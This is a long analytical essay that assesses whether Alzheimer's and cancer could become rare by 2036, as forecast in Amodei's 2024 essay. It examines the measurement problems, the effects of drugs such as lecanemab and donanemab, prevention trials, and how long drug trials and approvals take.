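Death certificates are the best source for cancer but a poor one for Alzheimer's. They gave Alzheimer's as the underlying cause of 116,022 American deaths in 2024, while the Chicago study implies that about 700,000 people had Alzheimer's dementia when they died in 2020. Many of them died of something else, but severe dementia leaves people unable to swallow properly or move around, which can lead to pneumonia, and the doctor may record only the pneumonia. Another study attributed 14% of deaths among Americans aged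 70 or over to dementia between 2000 and 2009, although only 5% of their death certificates named it as the underlying cause.

Recording habits also differ from place to place. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that Alzheimer's dementia is more common among older people in New York (12.7%) than in South Dakota (10.5%). Yet New York's recorded death rate from Alzheimer's is 16 per 100,000 residents, while South Dakota's is 55. The small age difference between the two populations can't explain this gap. A much more likely explanation is that doctors in the two states fill in death certificates differently.

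Doctors' habits in recording causes of death also change over time. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's rose by 134% between 2000 and 2024, partly because the population aged and fewer people died of other things first, but probably also because doctors became more willing to record Alzheimer's as the cause. Some form of dementia was the underlying cause of 303,984 deaths in 2024. If doctors attributed all of them to Alzheimer's, the recorded number of Alzheimer's deaths would be 2.6 times as high. If blood tests made doctors more cautious about naming Alzheimer's, the number could fall sharply without any progress against the disease.

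Insurance claims cover far more people than any study can examine. About a third of the people on Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, who died in 2019 had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's or another dementia in their claims. But claims count only people whom a doctor has diagnosed, and doctors miss dementia more often in some groups than in others. Among older Black Americans, 13.8% have a dementia diagnosis in Medicare records, but an estimated 19% have Alzheimer's dementia alone, based on the Chicago study. For older white Americans, the two figures are almost the same, at about 10%.

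A fall in insurance claims can also be misleading. *Recent global trends in the prevalence and incidence of dementia* (2016) describes German insurance data in which new cases fell by 3% a year, but warns that the fall may only reflect changes in how readily people sought help or doctors diagnosed dementia. An effective preventive treatment would probably raise claims at first, because people worried about their memory would have a new reason to see a doctor.

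### The decline that is already happening

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a group of people, called a cohort, and examining all of them at regular intervals to see who develops dementia. They can then calculate age-specific incidence, the rate of new cases among people of a given age.

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Its researchers test participants' memory at regular examinations and send those who do badly for further tests. A panel that includes a neurologist then reviews every possible case of dementia. The researchers compared four periods between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, using data from 5,205 people aged 60 or over. After adjustment for age and sex, the share who developed dementia within five years fell from 3.6% in the first period to 2.8%, 2.2% and finally 2.0%, a decline of 20% per decade.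 The decline occurred only among people who had finished high school. Alzheimer's alone fell by 12% per decade, but there were only 264 cases, so chance could just about explain that fall.

The Alzheimer Cohorts Consortium combined Framingham with six European studies to get a more reliable answer. *Twenty-seven-year time trends in dementia incidence in Europe and the United States* (Wolters, Chibnik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 49,202 people aged 65 or over, of whom 4,253 developed dementia. Each research team ran the same analysis on its own data, and the consortium pooled the results from studies long enough to show a trend. Between 1988 and 2015, dementia incidence at a given age fell by 13% per decade (margin of error 7% to 19%). It fell faster in men (24%) than in women (8%). The incidence of Alzheimer's diagnosed from symptoms fell by 16% per decade.

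Even in good cohorts, estimates vary with the years and ages chosen. In the consortium's analysis, which began about a decade later and left out people in their early sixties, Framingham's decline was only 7% per decade, and the margin of error included no decline. The Alzheimer's Association also cites a worldwide review in which dementia became less common between 1977 and 2017 while Alzheimer's held steady.

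Nobody is sure why dementia has declined. The usual explanations are better education and better treatment of blood pressure, but adjusting for such factors did not eliminate the trend in Framingham. Alzheimer's drugs cannot have contributed much, because none available at the time altered the course of the disease.

Newer evidence mostly points the same way. In Hisayama, a small Japanese town, more than 90% of older residents have taken part in each full dementia survey since 1985. Ohara, Minohara and colleagues (2025), in *Thirty-seven-year trends in the prevalence, incidence, and prognosis of dementia*, followed three groups of residents for ten years each, starting in 1988, 2002 and 2012. Incidence at a given age rose by 68% from the first group to the second, then fell by 40% from the second to the third, which brought it almost back to its starting level (1.68 × 0.60 = 1.01). *Secular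 trends in incidence, survival, and health status at diagnosis of dementia* (2025), which used Swedish registers of diagnoses instead of examinations, reports a 24% fall in new diagnoses, from 6.65 per 1,000 people a year in 2012 to 5.08 in 2022. The pandemic may have exaggerated the end of that decline by keeping people away from doctors.

The decline may not have lasted in England and Wales, a possibility raised by Chen, Bandosz and colleagues (2023) in *Downward dementia trend goes into reverse in England and Wales?* The decline could stop elsewhere too, because obesity and diabetes, which increase the risk of dementia, have become more common in many countries.

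For the forecast to come true, Alzheimer's would have to decline much faster than it has been. A fall of 13% to 20% by 2036 would only continue the trend. A fall of 40% would be impressive, but Hisayama had one that large without a new drug. At 13% per decade, Alzheimer's would take about 215 years to fall by 95%, the reduction that Amodei's 2024 essay used for cancer.

### Patients who already have the disease

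Prevention, the essay's goal for Alzheimer's, lowers the number of people living with the disease only as existing patients die. Suppose a country has 7 million patients, 12% of them die each year, and a perfect preventive stops every new case from the start of 2034. At the end of 2036, three years later, the country would still have about 4.8 million patients (7 million × 0.88³).

Estimates for the United States give a less encouraging result. The Alzheimer's Association's projections imply about 9.5 million patients at the start of 2034. In 2020 about 700,000 of 6.1 million patients died, or 11.5%. The last column of the table assumes a much higher death rate, about 22% a year. That rate corresponds to an average survival of four years after diagnosis, the low end of the four to eight years that studies report.

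| | Illustration | US estimates | US estimates, shortest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start of 2034 | 7.0 million | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |
| Share who die each year | 12% | 11.5% | 22% |
| New cases from 2034 | None | None | None |
| Patients at the end of 2036 | 4.8 million | 6.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Fall in three years | 32% | 31% | 53% |

On the middle set of figures, the United States would have more people with Alzheimer's dementia at the end of 2036 than it had in 2020, even after three years with no new cases. About 860,000 patients would die during 2036, also more than in 2020. At a constant death rate of 11.5%, the number of patients would take until 2058 to fall by 95%. The decline would actually speed up as the remaining patients grew older, but not enough for the disease to be gone by 2036.

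Even this assumes the preventive works for people who already have mild cognitive impairment. If it worked only before symptoms began, many of the 4.2 million Americans whose impairment comes from Alzheimer's would still develop dementia.

A judge who used prevalence or deaths would wrongly conclude that a perfect preventive introduced in 2034 had failed. Either measure would fairly test a drug that restored patients' minds, or the literal claim that Alzheimer's had become a relic of the past. For prevention, the best measure is age-specific incidence in cohorts where researchers examine every member. It falls as soon as new cases stop, and it depends much less on whether people go to the doctor.

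### What cohorts could not settle by 2036

Most cohorts are too small to give a precise figure for one year. The consortium recorded about 17 new cases of dementia per 1,000 people a year, so a cohort of 5,000 would have about 83 a year. A 95% fall would leave about four cases and a 90% fall about eight, a difference that could arise by chance. Pooling several cohorts would help if they all used the same methods.

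The results would also arrive late. Ohara and colleagues followed their last group until about 2022 and published at the end of 2025. They averaged incidence over ten years, which would hide a sudden change. If new cases stopped at the start of 2034, a cohort followed from 2027 to 2036 would have seven years at the usual rate and three with no new cases, so its ten-year average would fall by only about 30%. A judge would need figures for each year, or at least for 2034 to 2036 separately.

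Cohorts that record only dementia can't show whether Alzheimer's has gone. Blood tests ruled out Alzheimer's in 19% of Norwegians with dementia, so preventing every case of it would probably cut dementia by 80% at most, and by less if other damage still made some people ill. A 95% threshold therefore makes sense only for dementia with Alzheimer's biomarkers, which researchers must measure with blood tests. They must also keep participation high. Only 51% of those invited took part in the Norwegian survey of people aged 70 or over, and those who didn't may have been in worse health.

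The forecast is harder to judge for the whole world. Wolters and colleagues noted that their findings applied to at most 16% of the world's population, and that studies in Japan, China and Nigeria had found stable or rising incidence. Without comparable cohorts in most poor countries, a judge could reach a verdict only for the United States and parts of Europe and Japan.

Researchers following a cohort also couldn't distinguish prevention from delay in so short a time. In the consortium's data, incidence rose from about 4 per 1,000 people a year at ages 65 to 69 to 65 per 1,000 at ages 85 to 89, doubling roughly every five years of age. Suppose everyone began taking a drug at the start of 2034 that postponed dementia by exactly five years. Researchers would find no new cases in 2034, 2035 or 2036, just as they would with a drug that prevented dementia entirely. Cases would return in 2039,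 at about half the old rate for each age.

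## What an Alzheimer's drug or preventive would have to show

Two approved drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, clear amyloid plaques from the brain and slow Alzheimer's a little. No drug has yet stopped or reversed the disease, and researchers are still testing whether any can prevent it. Newspapers might call any of these results a breakthrough, so anyone judging the forecast has to distinguish between slowing, stopping, reversing and preventing the disease.

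| Outcome | What happens to the patient | Has a drug achieved it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing decline | She gets worse, but takes longer to do so | Yes, modestly |
| Halting decline | She stays as she is | No |
| Restoring function | She regains lost memory and abilities | No |
| Preventing symptoms | She never becomes ill | Not in any trial so far |

Amodei's 2024 essay predicted only the prevention of Alzheimer's, while "relic of the past" also suggests that existing patients would regain function. A drug that only slowed or halted decline would fall well short of either.

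### How researchers measure decline

Most trials use a scale called the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows her well, then rates the patient in six areas: memory, orientation, judgement, life in the community, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each area gets a score from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe impairment), so the total runs from 0 to 18. People with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia usually score below 6.

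In the main lecanemab trial, Clarity AD, 1,795 people at that early stage received either the drug or a placebo every two weeks. They started with an average score of about 3.2. After 18 months the average had risen by 1.66 points on placebo and by 1.21 on lecanemab, according to the review *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*. The familiar figure of "27% slower" is the difference divided by the decline on placebo:

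(1.66 − 1.21) / 1.66 = 0.27

The trial's margin of error, 0.23 to 0.67 points, corresponds to anything from about 14% to 40%.

Patients on lecanemab got worse, though a patient who hears "27%" might expect to get 27% better. If people on placebo declined at a steady pace, they lost 1.21 points in about 13 months. People on the drug lost the same amount in 18 months, so a year and a half of infusions delayed the decline by about five months.

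| Result after 18 months | Average change in score | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.66 worse | – |
| Lecanemab | 1.21 worse | 0.45 |
| A complete halt | None | 1.66 |
| Full restoration | 3.2 better | About 4.8 |

Lecanemab therefore covered about a quarter of the distance to a halt and less than a tenth of the distance to restored function.

### Donanemab and diranersen

The main donanemab trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, lasted 76 weeks and had 1,736 participants. Its main scale was the iADRS, which runs from 0 to 144, with lower scores being worse. Among patients with low or medium levels of tau, those on placebo lost about 9.3 points and those on donanemab lost 3.25 fewer, a 35% slower decline. This doesn't show that donanemab works better than lecanemab, because the two trials had different patients and main scales.

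Eli Lilly (2023), which makes donanemab, reported that the drug slowed decline by 60% among participants at the earliest stage of disease. That is encouraging for prevention, but subgroup results often shrink in repeat trials. Eli Lilly also announced that 47% of patients on donanemab had not declined after a year, compared with 29% on placebo. Alzheimer's often progresses slowly enough for a patient to have a stable year without treatment, so only the difference, 18 in every 100 patients, could owe their stability to the drug.

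Diranersen, a Biogen drug that reduces the brain's production of tau, has had a bigger effect. In a mid-stage trial, patients on the 60-milligram dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo (Volpe 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*). The difference was 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. These figures imply that the placebo group got worse by about 2.9 points and the treated group by about 1.8, so most of the decline still happened. The effect may turn out to be smaller, because 60 milligrams was the most successful of several doses. Nobody knows why higher doses did no better, according to Bell (2026, *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*).

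A patient who would have gone from mild impairment to severe dementia in eight years would take eleven if she declined 27% more slowly throughout. The evidence beyond 18 months is weaker because trial organisers then offered the drug to everybody. *The Lecanemab Clarity AD Open-Label Extension in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares patients on lecanemab for up to four years with similar people from a separate study. For donanemab, PharmTech's *Lilly's Kisunla Demonstrates Growing Benefit in Treating Early Alzheimer's Disease* reports that over three years, patients who started early had a 27% lower risk of progressing than those who started late. Lecanemab's 27% is a different measure, the reduction in the average pace of decline.

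### Do such small differences matter?

In 2026 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, a review of drugs of this kind. According to its summary, the review covered randomised trials with at least a year of follow-up. It found that the drugs' average effect on thinking and the severity of dementia was below the established thresholds for a difference that matters.

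In *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026) objected that the review had pooled drugs with different targets and effects. *Beyond the Cochrane review* similarly objects that older, failed drugs diluted the results of lecanemab and donanemab. In *Letter to the editor*, the reviewers replied that they had also analysed each of the seven drugs separately, and that some of the older drugs had removed amyloid too.

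The two sides also disagree about what to compare the difference with. Lecanemab's 0.45 points are only 2.5% of the whole scale, but *Disease-modifying therapy with lecanemab for early Alzheimer's dementia* argues for comparing them with the patients' starting score of 3.2, which gives 14%. *Clinical meaningfulness of anti-amyloid therapies in early Alzheimer's disease* points out that half a point in one area can be the difference between slight trouble with shopping or social life and being unable to manage them alone. But an average of half a point doesn't mean that every patient gains that much.

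The thresholds are a little too strict for short trials. Researchers often treat a change of one to two points as the smallest that matters to a patient. Patients on placebo in Clarity AD got worse by only 1.66 points, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely would have missed a two-point threshold. In a longer trial, patients on placebo would get worse by more than two points, so such a drug could meet it.

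Who is right matters a great deal to a patient deciding on treatment but hardly matters for the forecast, because both sides agree that patients on these drugs keep getting worse.

### Why clearing plaques is not enough

Amyloid removal is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of longer life or better function, and it has already misled them once. Gantenerumab, an antibody made by Roche, removed a lot of amyloid plaque but didn't help patients, as *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* notes.

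Roche has re-engineered gantenerumab into trontinemab, which crosses from the blood into the brain much more easily. Roche (2025) reported that in an early trial, 91% of participants fell below the amyloid level that counts as positive on a brain scan, and fewer than 5% had brain swelling. It is now running two identical late-stage trials, TRONTIER 1 and 2, each for 800 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's. Alzforum's *PrevenTRON and Beyond* (2026) reported that both were still enrolling in July 2026. Treatment lasts 18 months, so the last participants can't finish before 2028. Until then, nobody will know whether clearing plaques faster helps patients more.

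Other kinds of early evidence can also mislead, as they did with semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug. People who took such drugs for diabetes seemed to develop dementia less often, so Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide in two trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, with a total of 3,808 patients with early-stage Alzheimer's. In November 2025, the company announced that some biomarkers had improved but that patients on semaglutide had declined as fast as those on placebo over two years.

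### Trials in people who are still well

To test prevention, researchers recruit people with preclinical Alzheimer's, who have the brain changes but no symptoms. Three large trials are under way.

| Trial | Drug | Participants | Main measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHEAD 3-45 | Lecanemab | About 1,400, with intermediate or high amyloid | Amyloid on scans, or scores on memory and thinking tests | Expected in 2028 |
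| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Donanemab | About 2,200, with high p-tau217 | Time until impairment | Date depends on how many people progress |
| PrevenTRON | Trontinemab | 1,600 planned, with high p-tau217 | Time until impairment | Recruiting in October 2026 |

Lilly began TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 in August 2021. Candidates had to be 55 to 80 years old, pass a memory test by telephone and have a blood test that pointed to amyloid. Participants can stay in the trial for up to 332 weeks (more than six years), according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reported that the trial was still running in September 2026. It is expected to finish in November 2027, according to the registry, but it ends only when a preset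 number of participants have progressed.

In PrevenTRON, a participant has progressed when her overall Clinical Dementia Rating, a single grade based on the same six areas, rises above zero. Dementia Community's *English NHS Trust opens UK recruitment for the PrevenTRON study* gives a date of 2028 for results. That looks optimistic for a trial that was still recruiting in late 2026, unless many participants progress quickly.

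These trials take years because few healthy people become impaired in any one year. Suppose 800 people take a drug, 800 take a placebo, and 6% of the placebo group, or 48 people, become impaired each year. If the drug cuts the risk by 30%, about 34 people on it become impaired in a year, and a difference of 14 could easily be due to chance. By a standard statistical formula, researchers would need about 250 cases across both groups to be likely to detect the effect, which would take about three years after everyone had joined.

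If a drug cut the risk by 95%, only two or three people a year would develop symptoms instead of 48, and the researchers would know within months that it worked. This supports Amodei's argument in his 2024 essay that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, including those for Alzheimer's. But the result would come that quickly only if the drug worked in people who were about to develop symptoms. A drug that worked only in people several years away from symptoms would show no effect at first, even if it protected them completely.

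Researchers face the same problem when they choose participants. People with a lot of p-tau217 progress sooner, so a trial can finish sooner, but treatment may already be too late for some of them. In A4, an earlier prevention trial, 31% of the participants in the highest third for p-tau217 already had tau tangles in the outer layer of the brain. Reisa Sperling, a neurologist who presented these data, thinks drugs against amyloid work less well once tangles have spread there. So if the current trials fail, the same drugs might still work in people who start them earlier.

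The A4 trial tested solanezumab, an antibody that doesn't clear plaques, in 1,169 people for about four and a half years. Those who took it declined at least as fast as those on placebo.

### Families with inherited Alzheimer's

Carriers of the rare mutations that nearly always cause Alzheimer's often fall ill before 60, and at about the same age as their affected parent. Researchers therefore know who will develop the disease and roughly when, so they can run a prevention trial with far fewer people.

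The results so far are mostly disappointing. In 2020 an international group called DIAN-TU reported that neither of two antibodies, gantenerumab and solanezumab, had slowed cognitive decline in a trial of 144 people. In 2022 a trial of another antibody, crenezumab, in 252 members of a large Colombian family also found no clear benefit.

DIAN-TU then kept some of its participants on gantenerumab at higher doses. Bateman and colleagues (2025) reported that the 22 who had started without symptoms and taken it longest, about eight years on average, had roughly half the risk of developing symptoms that untreated carriers had. This is the best sign yet that removing amyloid early can delay the disease, but the evidence is weak because the group was tiny, the margin of error just included no effect, and the untreated carriers were not a randomised control group. DIAN-TU is now running a trial in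 which carriers start treatment even earlier, before they have much amyloid.

### Who would need treatment, and by when

Vermunt and colleagues (2019) combined data from six groups of volunteers to estimate how long each stage of Alzheimer's lasts. For a 70-year-old with preclinical disease, they estimated 10 years without symptoms, 4 years of mild impairment and 6 years of dementia. On that timetable, a person who first has symptoms in 2036 began to accumulate amyloid around 2026, and one who develops dementia in 2036 has had amyloid plaques since about 2022. The stages are shorter in older people, so some of those who will fall ill in 2036 don't have plaques yet. Many others already do, and a vaccine that only stopped plaques from forming would come too late for them.

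For new cases to be rare in 2036, a drug must work in people who already have plaques. In the United States, at least 10 million people aged 65 or over have Alzheimer's biomarkers but still score normally on cognitive tests. How soon they must be treated depends on how long before symptoms treatment has to start.

| Treatment must start | Deadline for preventing new cases throughout 2036 |
|---|---|
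| Just before symptoms | End of 2035 |
| 3 years before | Start of 2033 |
| 5 years before | Start of 2031 |
| 10 years before | Start of 2026, already past |

If people have to start taking a drug five years before symptoms, any drug that makes new cases rare in 2036 would almost certainly have to be in human trials already. A drug that AI designs in 2030 could make new cases rare by then only if it works in people who are very close to symptoms.

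A drug would have to nearly stop the disease, not just slow it. Suppose 100 people in a town start to have symptoms each year. If a drug makes everyone approach that point 27% more slowly, 73 people a year reach it instead. To cut new cases by 95%, the drug would have to slow the approach by 95%.

Nearly everyone at risk would also have to take the drug. If blood tests identify 90% of future patients, 90% of those accept treatment and the drug protects 90% of those who take it, new cases fall by about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A 95% fall would require more than 98% at each step. Doctors could skip the tests and offer the drug to everyone over 55, but that is about 100 million Americans, most of whom would never develop Alzheimer's even without it.

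A preventive for that many healthy people has to be extremely safe. In TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, 24% of patients on donanemab had swelling or fluid in the brain visible on scans, and 6.1% had symptoms from it. At that rate, treating 10 million people would cause symptoms in about 600,000. Healthy people might do better, and Lilly is testing a different dosing schedule on about 800 extra participants in its prevention trial. Even so, it is hard to imagine governments giving a drug like this to everybody at risk. The "relatively simple interventions" that Amodei hoped for would have to be much safer and easier to take.

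### Proof of prevention and a fall in new cases

Alzheimer's can remain common for years after a trial proves that prevention works. Suppose one of the current trials shows in 2029 that a drug halves the risk of developing symptoms, and regulators approve it a year later. Newspapers would reasonably report that doctors could now prevent many cases of Alzheimer's. If 40% of the people at risk were taking the drug by 2036, there would be 20% fewer new cases than without it.

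Researchers might struggle to detect a fall that small, because dementia was already becoming rarer in the European and American cohorts without any such drug, and the pace of that decline is uncertain. The trial would be good evidence only for the weakest reading of the forecast, that a preventive exists.

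## Trials and drug approvals as early signs

Health statistics for 2036 won't appear until 2037 at the earliest, but any drug that makes cancer or Alzheimer's rare by 2036 has to go through human trials first. Companies announce most of those trials and regulators publish what they approve, so anyone judging the forecast can start collecting evidence now. Most drug news is weak evidence, though, because drugs that help a little go through the same stages as drugs that cure.

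### From the laboratory to wide use

A drug usually begins as a molecule that acts on a target in the body, such as a protein that a tumour needs in order to grow. Researchers spend several years improving the molecule and testing it in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases. In Phase 1, they look for a safe dose, often in a few dozen people. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, typically in one or two hundred patients. In Phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the existing treatment. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

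The average times in the table come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011–2020. The success rates cover the same decade and come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group.

| Stage | Average time | Cancer drugs that pass | Neurology drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 49% | 48% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 25% | 27% |
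| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 48% | 53% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 92% | 87% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 5.3% | 5.9% |

About one in nineteen cancer drugs that enter Phase 1 trials is eventually approved. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because researchers usually find out then whether acting on a drug's target helps patients.

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found a success rate of only 3.4% for cancer, using trial records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* gives a higher figure. Of 261 drugs first tested in the United States between 2007 and 2017, 27 (10.3%) were approved, and the outcome for most of the others was still undecided. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. A drug that fails against nine cancers and works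 against a tenth is one success out of one if researchers count drugs, but one out of ten if they count each use separately.

Alzheimer's drugs have a much worse approval record than neurology drugs in general. Cummings and colleagues (2014) found that companies tested 244 Alzheimer's compounds between 2002 and 2012, and regulators approved one of them.

Drug development has also slowed. The median time from first human trial to approval reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers (*Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval*, 2026). The median time to enrol patients rose to more than 16 months (IQVIA, *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth*, 2026), mainly because of the large number of cancer trials, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design,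 conduct, and analysis* reports that cancer trials take 30% to 40% longer than trials in other fields.

AI could plausibly shorten some of this by finding eligible patients, planning the next trial before the last one ends and drafting documents. Constantin reported that Anthropic's founders told investors the company's work can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". Faster regulatory review would take less than a year off the ten-year path, even if the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived. OpenAI, which has its own interest in faster drug development, notes that the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, while trials have lengthened.

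Even an approved drug may reach few people, because insurers and health services have to agree to pay for it and doctors have to prescribe it. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 and found that only 49% appeared on a list of the 3,000 top sellers in their first ten years. Sales are a crude measure, since an excellent drug for a rare disease can sell little, but a drug that makes a common disease disappear would presumably be on the list.

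### Why a count of approvals says little

Companies launched 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and the institute expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. If that pace held for ten years, patients would have about 750 more medicines even without a revolution in biology. The total number of approvals can't show whether Amodei's forecast is right, because the forecast could fail after 1,500 approvals and could in principle come true with twenty.

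One reason is that many approved cancer drugs extend life by very little. Davis and colleagues (2017) looked at 48 cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. At approval, there was good evidence of longer survival for only 24 of the 68 uses, with gains of 1.0 to 5.8 months and a median of 2.7. At least three years later, there was still no good evidence for 33 of the 68 uses that the drugs lengthened or improved patients' lives.

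A gain of 2.7 months matters to patients, but it has almost no long-run effect on the death rate. If a drug delayed every cancer death by 2.7 months, the first year would have 2.7 months without cancer deaths, so that year's total would fall by 22%. From the second year on, deaths postponed from the previous year would replace those postponed to the next, and the total would return almost to its old level. Ten such drugs, arriving a year apart, would keep the death rate about 22% lower while they were arriving, but they would never reduce it by 95%.

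Approvals can also rest on surrogate endpoints. In cancer trials, these are usually tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab, which cuts off a tumour's blood supply, roughly doubled progression-free survival in one trial in advanced breast cancer, from 5.9 months to 11.8. The FDA approved it for that use in 2008. Patients on the drug did not live significantly longer, later trials found a smaller effect on tumour growth, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

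That was an accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up on 46 such approvals granted to cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017.

| Outcome after more than five years | Number of approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
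| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Shown to lengthen life or improve its quality | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Its figure is smaller than the first row's because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate endpoint as confirmation of the original one. If the same thing happens with drugs approved in the early 2030s, more than half of them will still lack evidence in 2036 that they help patients live longer or better.

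In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, the first new Alzheimer's drug in almost two decades, because it removed amyloid plaques. Only one of its two main trials had suggested any benefit to patients. Few doctors prescribed it, and Biogen, its maker, abandoned it in 2024. Anyone who judged progress against Alzheimer's by counting approvals in 2021 would have overestimated it.

### The objection that human testing takes too long

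Most experts who publicly rejected Amodei's deadline thought ten years was too short, and several cited the length of human trials. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, collected some of their reactions on 12 November 2026. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is optimistic about AI in medicine, wrote that curing all these diseases in ten years was "impossible", and Karl Lauterbach reached the same conclusion. David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" because, he said, biology is still mostly unmapped and randomized human trials are the slowest step.

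Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026) summarises *Here's how AI is hijacking the drug industry from the inside*, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 4 December. According to the summary, the article argues that curing humanity's ills within the decade is impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. Seven years is about right for the trials alone, which OpenAI puts at an average of 7.5 years for 2014–2018. The ten-year figures are higher partly because they include the regulator's review and the gaps between trials.

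Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, made a more careful version of the same point in a post that Marcus reproduced. He wrote that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s, and he thought advanced cancer would more realistically become a chronic disease, like HIV. That would be a large success if judged by deaths, but many people would still have cancer.

All of these people know far more about drug development than most AI researchers do. But they are reasoning from the drugs companies have tested so far, and Amodei is predicting much better ones.

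### Amodei's reply, and how far it works

Amodei had already answered the objection in his 2024 essay. He accepted that bureaucracy slows trials, but thought that much of the delay came from having to evaluate drugs that "barely work", because a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance without a huge study. He argued that the whole process goes faster when something works really well, and cited the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months and in his view should have taken about two. He concluded that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" needed to get it right.

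The statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose patients with a certain advanced cancer live for a median of 12 months on the existing treatment, and half the patients in a trial get a new drug instead. What limits the trial is the number of deaths, since each death adds information about which treatment is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, by the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly

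deaths = 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old treatment.

| | Drug that adds two months of life | Drug that cuts the death rate by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 12/14 = 0.86 | 0.2 |
| Deaths needed | About 1,320 | About 12 |
| Length of trial, if 60 patients join each month | 38 months | 3.5 months |
| Patients enrolled by then | About 2,300 | About 210 |

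So it takes about one-eleventh as long to show that the stronger drug works. But Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that a drug that is more likely to work doesn't take less time to prove, because researchers still have to wait to see who survives (reported by the AI news site Transformer, August 2026). She is right about trials that test whether patients stay in remission for five years, which take five years however good the drug is. But a trial that tests whether fewer patients are dying does give an earlier answer when the drug is very good.

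COVID vaccines are a less helpful precedent than they look. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA gave the vaccine emergency authorisation on 18 December. Of about 30,000 people in the main trial, 196 fell ill with COVID, and 185 of them had received the placebo. The effect was very strong, as Amodei's argument requires. But the trial also produced results within months because the virus was spreading fast and people fell ill within days of infection. The US government had paid for doses in advance, and scientists had already worked for years on related viruses. Full approval came in January 2022, almost two years after the first injection.

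The fast trial of an excellent vaccine did not bring an immediate fall in COVID deaths. More Americans died of COVID in 2021, when vaccines were available, than in 2020. Many people refused the vaccines or had to wait for them, and new variants spread more easily.

Cancer has better precedents. Imatinib, the first of the drugs that transformed treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, was first given to a patient in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001. In the Phase 1 trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose and whose disease was not yet advanced. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took two years and eight months from first patient to approval in 2015. Both approvals rested on surrogate endpoints. They were among the fastest in the history of cancer drugs, and no cancer drug has gone from first patient to approval in one year. They suggest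 that three years is realistic for a drug with an obvious effect.

Early trial results can mislead when the important events happen late. In 2010, 675 people with advanced melanoma entered a trial of vemurafenib, which blocks a mutated protein found in about half of melanomas. An early analysis showed a 63% lower risk of death than on chemotherapy, and the FDA approved the drug in August 2011. Then most of the tumours became resistant. With longer follow-up, median survival was 13.6 months on vemurafenib and 9.7 on chemotherapy. The early result was correct for the first few months, but it didn't mean that melanoma was nearly beaten. A one-year trial can't distinguish a cure from a two-year remission, and some breast cancers come back after fifteen years.

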